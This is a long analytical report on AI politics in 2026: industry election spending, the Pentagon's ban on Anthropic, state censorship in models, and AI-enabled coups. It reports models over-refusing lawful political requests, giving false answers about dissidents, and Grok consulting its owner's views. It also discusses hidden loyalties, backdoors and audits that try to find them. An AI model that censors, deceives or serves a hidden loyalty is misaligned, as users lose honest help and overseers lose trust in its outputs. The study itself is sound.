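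Leading the Future did badly in its riskier races. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future and a related committee backed a losing Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future's candidates for competitive House seats in Montana and North Carolina also lost. These defeats came amid a national Democratic landslide, so AI policy may have had little to do with them. Public First also backed several Republicans who lost.

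Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both networks had mostly stopped spending directly on candidates by the general election. Voters had become hostile to data centres, and in an exit poll two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested about the Bores race.

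Funding a winning candidate does not guarantee that candidate's support on policy. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Public First backed Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI Act, and both will enter Congress.

### How well the states withstood the money

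State laws survived Leading the Future's first election. Illinois's legislators passed SB 315 two months after the network spent more than $1 million on a congressional primary in their state, and Pritzker signed it the month after Bores lost. But the network concentrated on Congress, which could override every state's laws at once, so the election was only an indirect test of whether state legislatures can resist its spending. The 99–1 Senate vote came before the super PACs existed, so it is not evidence of resistance to them.

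Ordinary lobbying and lawsuits did more to weaken state laws than election money did. Legislators in California and New York passed strict bills, but California's governor vetoed one and New York's governor insisted on softening the other. Dividing power among fifty states did not prevent this, because a company could still concentrate on each state's governor, who holds a veto. None of the episodes in California, New York and Colorado proves capture, since each governor had a plausible policy reason, but all three moved the rules in the direction most of the industry wanted.

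Divisions within the AI industry also helped the states. Anthropic supported SB 53 and SB 315 and paid for much of the campaign against Leading the Future. If the large developers had agreed on preemption, legislators would have faced the same spending with far less money opposing it. Public First's successes also carry a risk of capture through strict rules, because some of the strongest advocates of regulation in the new Congress owe part of their campaign support to a company that regulation would cover.

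A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats will have 56, so the industry's allies can probably block a national safety law. Ordinary bills to preempt state laws also need 60 votes, so the states keep their authority as long as neither side has that many.

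## The Pentagon, Anthropic and government control over deployment

A government can legislate for AI developers in general, but it can also put pressure on one developer, as its customer or by restricting whom else it may supply. In 2026 the Trump administration did both to Anthropic. It tried to make the company drop two limits on military use of its Claude models, and later stopped the release of a new model over cybersecurity concerns.

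### A contract with two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help the department adopt AI. The fullest account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

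Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave its commercial customers. Its policy allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do nor enforce the policy by technical means. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at first, and it granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

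In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a new term allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and an under secretary, Emil Michael, began trading draft wording in December. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, which left less room for an exception.

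When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Treating Claude as too dangerous to use is hard to reconcile with forcing Anthropic to supply it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

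### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have stopped an aircraft maker with a Pentagon contract from using Claude in its payroll department.

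Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the annual loss from ending the agreement. The threat worked like McChesney's rent extraction, except that the government sought a contract term instead of a donation in exchange for relief.

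Agencies with no military role, including the federal personnel office and the housing finance regulator, complied within hours. The justification came after the announcement. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two laws and two courts

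Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue twice. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and section 4713 of title 41 is part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that companies excluded under the 2018 law can take their challenge straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed there and in San Francisco on 9 March.

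In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, but not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memo had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason its risk level had risen. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

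Michael's main technical concern in the memo, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, also turned out to be wrong. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Michael repeated the claim in a court declaration on 17 March but left it out of his next one, a week later. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude.

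The D.C. Circuit took a different view of the case on 25 September, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Section 4713 is broader than section 3252 because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority took "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling how a product works, so Anthropic's good intentions were no defence. Katsas wrote that the definition hinges "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and thought that section 4713, like section 3252, required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department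 Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The majority's answer to the point about access was a good one, which was that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and a model that nobody can alter from outside can still refuse. But there was little evidence that this endangered military operations. One incident involved staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the more restrictive commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. The other began when an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The company took no action to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection. The majority still found the Pentagon's fear reasonable. It held that the law required only that, and that courts should resolve ambiguities in the government's favour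 where national security is at stake, as Steptoe reports.

Anthropic argues that this reading makes a law aimed at hostile foreigners presumptively cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic somewhat overstates this, because the Pentagon must still identify a risk to national security. But for AI companies the test would be easy to meet, since almost every commercial model has some trained refusals.

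The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had operated under the same two limits for years and raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Each explanation probably fits part of what happened. The refused term can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from contractors' private business.

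The D.C. Circuit's ruling let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling still protected Anthropic's other business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all of its active judges. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear it. The forecast was based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to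 appeal against Lin's ruling.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's argument starts from democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president who wages war badly but cannot remove Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on. The government also has a practical concern, because a commander under attack could not stop to ask a company for permission. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. Accepting one company's list of forbidden uses would also make it harder for the Pentagon to reject the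 next company's, and a future supplier might object to defending a particular ally.

Anthropic argues that a supplier who declines to sell for one purpose is not commanding the army, because the army can buy elsewhere. The company also thinks that "lawful" is too weak a limit on domestic surveillance, since legislators wrote existing law before AI changed what surveillance could do. Suppose an agency may lawfully read public posts and buy commercial location records. No agency used to have enough analysts to combine those records for everyone, which gave Americans some protection, but a model could do much of that work. The executive branch also decides, often in secret, what it considers lawful, so a promise to obey the law leaves the judgement to the body that wants to do the surveillance. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, which its developer is well placed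 to know.

These principles conflict less than the two sides suggested. The Pentagon could have ended the agreement and bought another model, which would have preserved both its authority over military policy and Anthropic's right to refuse. Amodei had offered to help with the switch. A real conflict arises only when one company alone can supply a capability the military needs. A refusal then comes close to a veto, and Congress would be better placed than a company executive or a cabinet secretary to decide whether to compel the company.

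### What rival suppliers changed

Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". His word alone is weak evidence about the safeguards, because OpenAI had just gained from Anthropic's loss. But the deal weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, because the Pentagon could now get advanced AI without Claude.

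Competition favours the buyer in such disputes. Suppose five companies could do the work, and each independently has an even chance of refusing some surveillance use. The chance that all five refuse is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Having many capable suppliers therefore keeps any one of them from dictating military policy, but it gives the public little protection against a use that most of them would refuse. Only a legal limit on surveillance would bind the government whichever company it bought from.

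Anthropic regained some leverage in April 2026, when it announced Mythos, a model its customers could not easily replace, and offered it to the government for defensive cybersecurity work. White House officials and Amodei discussed working together that month, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin took this as further evidence that the government did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. The episode also suggests that a supplier's power to refuse depends heavily on how far ahead its technology is, and such a lead can disappear within months.

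Some employees and lobbyists of Anthropic's competitors took its side in court. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a supporting brief in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Four trade associations also filed in support, including TechNet (2026) and CCIA, the group that had campaigned for federal preemption. The associations had reason to worry that their own members could face the same treatment in a future contract dispute.

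### Export controls and Fable 5

Procurement lets a government choose only what it buys and, within limits, what its contractors use. Export controls reach further because they can stop a developer from supplying anyone else. In June 2026 the administration used them to stop the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, citing cybersecurity. The Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to permit more uses of Claude, whereas this order prevented the company from offering Fable 5 at all.

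The cybersecurity concern was plausible. Anthropic had itself briefed senior officials about Mythos before letting outsiders use it, and had directed the model towards defensive work. But the order came three months after Lin blocked the ban, while the company was still suing the government, so the timing does not show whether the motive was safety or pressure.

A company would find an export order harder to challenge than a procurement ban. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by agencies, and Lin relied on it for several of her findings against the Pentagon. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American statute on exports of commercial technology, exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. A company facing an export order could still bring constitutional claims, such as retaliation for speech,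 but it could not rely on the ordinary requirement that an agency justify its decision.

There are good reasons to let officials act quickly and keep some test results secret. If a model could help thousands of people break into hospitals or power stations, a month of hearings before any order would be dangerous, and publishing the full test results might help attackers. But an official could also use that speed and secrecy to punish a critic or help a competitor.

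### Separating safety control from political leverage

The Pentagon's handling of Section 3252 shows where the law's sensible safeguards can fail. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that discussed no alternatives. The regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, wrote it instead. He explained that a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI assessments, but he still had a conflict of interest.

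The most useful safeguard would have been for the Pentagon to show Anthropic its reasons before acting on them. The company could have explained within a day that it had no way to switch Claude off. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. The court nonetheless found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. It treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand as harmless, on the ground that the procedure would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning gives officials less of a legal duty to hear evidence the more firmly they have already made up their minds. Lin took the better view that more complete information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

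Such procedures need not delay an urgent order. The government could block a dangerous release on its own authority for, say, 14 days, after which it would have to show a judge its evidence, in private where necessary, to extend the order. It could also name the test the model must pass for the order to end. These rules would prevent officials from using uncertainty as leverage over a company, while barely hindering those acting for safety.

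Consistency is another way to tell the two apart. If a model's hacking ability justifies an export order, the same order should apply to any rival model with that ability, even if its maker is on good terms with the White House. The administration's conduct towards Anthropic was inconsistent. Officials tried to sign a new contract with the company the day after the designation, which they would not have done if they thought it might sabotage their weapons.

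In court, the government described the section 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had described his order. Its lawyers told Lin, for example, that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Yet Hegseth never withdrew his order. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with questions and worries, which suggests that a threat can affect customers who don't know that officials wouldn't defend it in court.

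### What restrained the government

The courts gave Anthropic real but uneven protection. Lin blocked the widest measures 27 days after Trump announced them, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. It reasoned that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. It decided the case 200 days after Anthropic filed, when the Pentagon was days away from its deadline for ending all work with the company. If only one court had been able to hear the dispute, a few judges would have decided whether Anthropic won or lost nearly everything.

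Congress did much less. It had written the safeguards in section 3252 and was supposed to enforce some of them, but the committees did not ask Hegseth for the discussion of alternatives that his letters lacked. They also did not need to wait for the lawsuits to end before considering which forms of domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons the military may use. A statute on this would bind every supplier and every later defense secretary, so the limits would not depend on the conscience of whichever company holds the contract.

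Anthropic's refusal kept the two limits in its contracts but did not stop the Pentagon from seeking a model without them from another supplier. The company could afford to refuse because most of its income came from elsewhere. A start-up with the Pentagon as its main customer would probably have signed, and nobody outside the negotiations would have known that it had objected.

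## Models made to favour a government or an owner

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for more purposes but did not ask the company to change what Claude tells people. Governments and owners can also try to change what a model tells people, and some of their methods are much easier for outsiders to detect than others.

### Five ways to change what a model favours

A language model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, so it tends to repeat the views that appear most often there. A state can fill the internet with favourable articles and remove critical ones, and a developer can choose which sites to copy. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much text it takes to shift a model. They took Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese text, and trained it further on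 news scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of the time the new version answered Chinese-language questions about China's politics more favourably to the government than the original did. Unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics had a weaker effect. Outsiders can look for scripted articles in a public dataset, but they do not know exactly what commercial developers train on.

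Developers then have people score or compare the model's answers, and train it further to make the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the developer tells these raters to mark down criticism of a particular leader, the model will learn to avoid such criticism. Outsiders can see the model's answers but rarely the instructions given to raters.

Some developers also write a specification of how the model should behave, which raters or another AI system use to grade its answers. If the specification is published, anyone can compare it with the model's conduct, but outsiders cannot check whether the company also used rules it kept private.

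The quickest method is to edit the system prompt, the instructions that the company adds to every conversation before the user's first message. One employee can do this in minutes, without retraining the model, and the change affects every user at once. Users can sometimes get a model to output its system prompt, although the output may contain errors.

A company can also run a separate program that checks each answer and blocks some. These filters are often the easiest method to notice. Pan and Xu found in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that certain questions made Baidu's Ernie Bot suggest a change of topic and erase the conversation. If a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can run it without the company's filter and see which restrictions remain.

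A model's own explanation for a refusal is unreliable. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a report by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders but then wrote flyers attacking President Trump or King Charles. Outsiders learn more by asking two questions that differ in only one detail, such as the country, and comparing the answers. This can show that a model treats two governments differently, but not which of the five methods caused the difference or whether anyone intended it.

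### China's content rules

China regulates the political content of AI models openly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of 12 values, including patriotism and harmony. The measures also ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before release. According to official figures that Pan and Xu cite, 238 services completed this process in 2024.

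Since 1 November 2025, a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), has turned the general clauses into tests. A developer may not use a data source if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", and must train and assess the people who label its data. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must contain none of 31 listed risks, which include discrimination as well as political risks. This test applies to the model's raw output, before any filter, so a company has to train the limits into the model itself, and they remain in any copy of the weights it publishes.

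The standard also directs companies to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit banned content, and to answer all others. It builds on a 2024 document, which the American research centre CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Under that document, a model had to refuse at least 95% of sampled questions from a bank of forbidden ones, and no more than 5% from a bank of acceptable ones. On paper, a company can therefore fail by refusing too much as well as too little.

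Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies also hold many of the seats on the committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act, where they can influence what fairness means. But in China the state had already set the political aims, and the companies worked out how to meet them. The government is bending the rules in its own favour by deciding what a model may say about government conduct that citizens might criticise.

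### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones, testing some in 2023 and others in 2025. They used 145 questions about Chinese politics, compiled in June 2023 from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors removed from social media. They asked almost every model each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

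Some Chinese models gave false answers instead of refusing. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, against 6% to 10% for the American models in the same comparison.

Censorship has removed much of what a model would need to learn from Chinese training data, which could explain part of the gap. But the Chinese models also refused far more often than the American ones when Pan and Xu asked in English. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions about China, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model from before the Interim Measures, refused least, but its academic origins may be the reason. Pan and Xu do not claim to prove that regulation caused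 the refusals, and they deliberately chose more questions on topics that China censors.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, isolated the effect of the country more cleanly. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, split equally between China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, with only the names of the cities and the government changed. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the English requests about China, 24% about the foreign democracy and 28.5% about the invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the cities were Chinese.

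The Chinese models were particularly likely to refuse requests to organise people. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise support for the government, but only 24% of requests to express a pro-government opinion. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could lead people to act together.

Yet the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. They could usually distinguish criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify such criticism, three of the four did so correctly about 95% of the time. The models may refuse it because their developers fear punishment for an answer more than complaints about a refusal. If wrongly answering a question harms a company 50 times as much as wrongly refusing one, the company does best to refuse any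 question with more than about a 2% chance of being forbidden. It would then censor more than the government had asked, despite the rule against excessive refusals.

Counting refusals can understate the restrictions. When Liu and colleagues asked the same questions in Chinese, the models evaded 23% of the political requests without refusing outright, often by pointing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. The evidence that Chinese models are more restrictive about politics in general is weaker than the evidence that they are more restrictive about China. The gap between Chinese and other models was 18 percentage points wider for political than for non-political harmful requests, but this difference disappeared when the researchers left out two permissive American models.

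### Foreign censorship in American models

American models also treat authoritarian governments more gently in some tests, although the Chinese government does not regulate their developers. The four American models in Liu's experiment refused 23% of requests about China and almost none of the other requests. The Oversight Board asked ten models, nearly all of them American, for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer countries, even though the researchers were in Australia.

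The averages hide large differences between models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Trump. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five about Xi, while Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash refused no political request about any country. Five attempts per leader is a small sample, but a developer can evidently build a model that does not apply one country's speech laws to users in another. Some refusals may reflect concern for the user, since a protest flyer can lead to prison in Thailand, but that concern makes less sense when the user is in Australia.

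State media can also affect a model's answers when it doesn't refuse a question. In CulturaX, a public training dataset, Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million Chinese-language documents to news that the state had scripted or curated. These were only 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but the share reached 24% among documents mentioning some political leaders and institutions. Just 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text.

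Waight and colleagues could not inspect the training data of commercial models, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75% of comparisons. Chinese-language writing might be more favourable to China for reasons unrelated to the state, but the experiment with Llama shows that state-scripted news can produce such an effect. The researchers think the influence has been unintentional so far, but a government that reads their results now has a reason to publish more text for models to train on.

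*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared 14 models in six languages and found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer questions about political figures when asked in Russian. Its count of refusals includes some answers in which a model only said it did not know the person, so not every refusal was censorship.

### The American order against "woke AI"

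The American government has used its purchasing power to influence what models say. Trump's Executive Order 14319 of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Truth-seeking means putting accuracy and objectivity first and admitting uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means not manipulating answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas. Unlike China's rules, the order does not restrict what companies may offer the public.

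It was aimed at a real problem. In 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, apparently because the company had overcorrected for a lack of diversity. A government department has good reason not to want a tool that alters history to suit its developer's social views, whatever those views are.

But the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it calls one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI, according to the text in the Federal Register. It names no conservative counterpart. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said the order was mainly aimed at DEI, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). The order's definition of DEI covers suppressing facts about race and sex, which almost anyone would call bias, but it also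 covers incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which scholars study and debate. A developer eager for government contracts might train its model to avoid or dismiss these subjects.

The guidance for agencies is milder. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 11 December 2025, mentions "woke" only when it cites the order's title. Companies must give agencies enough information to show that a model follows the principles, such as summaries of its training and evaluation scores. CDO Magazine reported that agencies should not ask for the model's weights. Axios compared the approach to the ordinary handling of high-risk contracts. It also noted that national security systems are exempt, though the guidance encourages agencies to apply it to them.

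Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal policies, according to GovExec (2025). Two weeks after that deadline, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting companies evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation makes it harder for officials to dictate answers, but also makes the promise of neutrality hard to check. Anthropic, for instance, reports a 94% score for political even-handedness on a test it designed.

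The order's two principles on their own require neutrality, but its preamble and definitions show which departures from it the administration cares about. How agencies apply the order will therefore matter more than its wording. Agencies could reduce suspicion of favouritism by testing models with paired questions, such as requests for the best case for and against a policy of each party, and publishing all the answers. If a developer angered the president and an agency then rejected its model despite a good score on such a test, outsiders would have good evidence that the government favoured a particular viewpoint.

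### Grok and its owner's opinions

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers questions on X, the social network he also owns. Early on 14 May 2025, someone at the company changed Grok's system prompt. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Two days later xAI publicly blamed an "unauthorized modification", The Decoder (2025) reported.

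xAI said that whoever made the unauthorised change to Grok had bypassed its review process. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. Both changes suited Musk's views or interests, but that does not show that he ordered them, since an employee might have wanted to please him.

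A different problem appeared in July, after xAI released Grok 4. Users found that when they asked for its opinion on controversial subjects, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said about them. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as the company's product, it should agree with the company or its owner. The company changed the system prompt to tell Grok to reach its own conclusions. If xAI's account is right, nobody had told the model to consult Musk's views, so reading the published prompt would not have revealed the cause.

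Publishing prompts still helps, because journalists can compare versions and ask about a suspicious edit. But a company could publish one prompt and run another. An outside auditor could check for this by comparing the digital fingerprint of the published prompt with that of the one in use. A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character.

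OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are long public documents that describe how the companies' models should behave. They give users a standard to hold the companies to, and under Anthropic's, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But each company can amend its document whenever it likes. The word "constitution" suggests a limit on those in charge, and amending a national constitution usually requires more than the government's own consent.

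A company could bind itself a little by publishing every change to its model's specification in advance, with reasons, and requiring its board to approve changes that affect how the model treats the company or the government. An outside body with a veto would be a stronger check, but whoever captured that body could block good changes or demand bad ones. Governments can also privately press a company to amend its specification. The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies disclose government requests that affect what their models say, as social media companies already do for some requests to remove posts.

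### Could AI help a few people seize power?

The most extreme worry is that someone could use loyal AI systems to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policy, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. They expect AI to surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks, and to be able to replace many of these soldiers and officials. AI systems will not necessarily refuse an unlawful order unless someone has trained them to. If AI replaces enough of the people who might refuse, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could seize power with very few human helpers, even in an established democracy.

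Davidson and colleagues describe three ways that AI might help a leader or small group seize power. A president could insist that the AI systems in the army and civil service obey him personally instead of the law. They call this singular loyalty. A developer could give its models a hidden loyalty, so that they appear to serve their users but act for someone else when the opportunity arises. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion and hacking to gain power.

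The argument depends heavily on AI being able to replace people who would refuse to help a plotter. Governments might keep humans in charge of weapons and communications for many years, and the plotter could not be sure that an untested system would do as he wished. Rival developers may also have models that are nearly as good, which would help a government or the public to resist him. But he might succeed by replacing only the few hundred people whose refusal would have stopped him.

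Others argue that AI systems seizing power for themselves are the greater danger. If developers cannot make a system reliably pursue the goals they choose, they also cannot make it reliably loyal to someone plotting to seize power. But a plotter who gave such a system weapons and authority would make it easier for the system to take over. If developers do solve this problem, human plotters become more dangerous, because their systems would obey them.

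Hidden loyalties are hard to find by questioning a model. If a model shows its loyalty in only one of every million ordinary conversations, an auditor who samples 10,000 has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Researchers therefore plant a loyalty or other hidden aim in a test model and see whether auditors who do not know about it can find it. Studies in 2026 suggest that auditors can find some planted aims, and that access to the model's training data or internal workings helps. A skilled plotter might hide a loyalty better than the researchers do, so a clean audit reduces the risk but does not remove it. China's standard already requires developers to check their models regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), but a government could still make models loyal to itself.

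To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues want developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their most capable models with several other parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely and buy systems for critical work from several independent suppliers. An executive planning a coup would be unlikely to enforce these rules against himself, so people outside his control would have to run the audits. Sharing the models would give more people the chance to misuse or steal them.

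Using several AI suppliers reduces the risk that most of a country's systems have hidden loyalties, but increases the risk that at least one does. If each of five suppliers has an independent 10% chance of a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least three do is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single supplier, while the chance that at least one does rises to 41%. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if no system can do great damage alone, for example because important orders need the agreement of systems from different companies. These figures don't hold if all five companies train on the same tainted data, or if the same government can pressure all of them.

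Training models to refuse unlawful orders would make a coup harder, whoever supplied them. But in a crisis, the plotters and their opponents may both claim to be the lawful government, and a model that refused the wrong side could help the coup succeed. Legislators could reduce this danger by deciding in advance which orders need confirmation from a court or Congress, instead of leaving developers to decide this in a specification only they can amend.

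## Private verifiers licensed by the state

Outside auditors could check a model for hidden loyalties and many other faults, but someone has to decide who is fit to audit and who pays. Under one proposal, the government would license private verifiers and AI developers would choose among them. California adopted part of this idea in September 2026.

### A market for regulation

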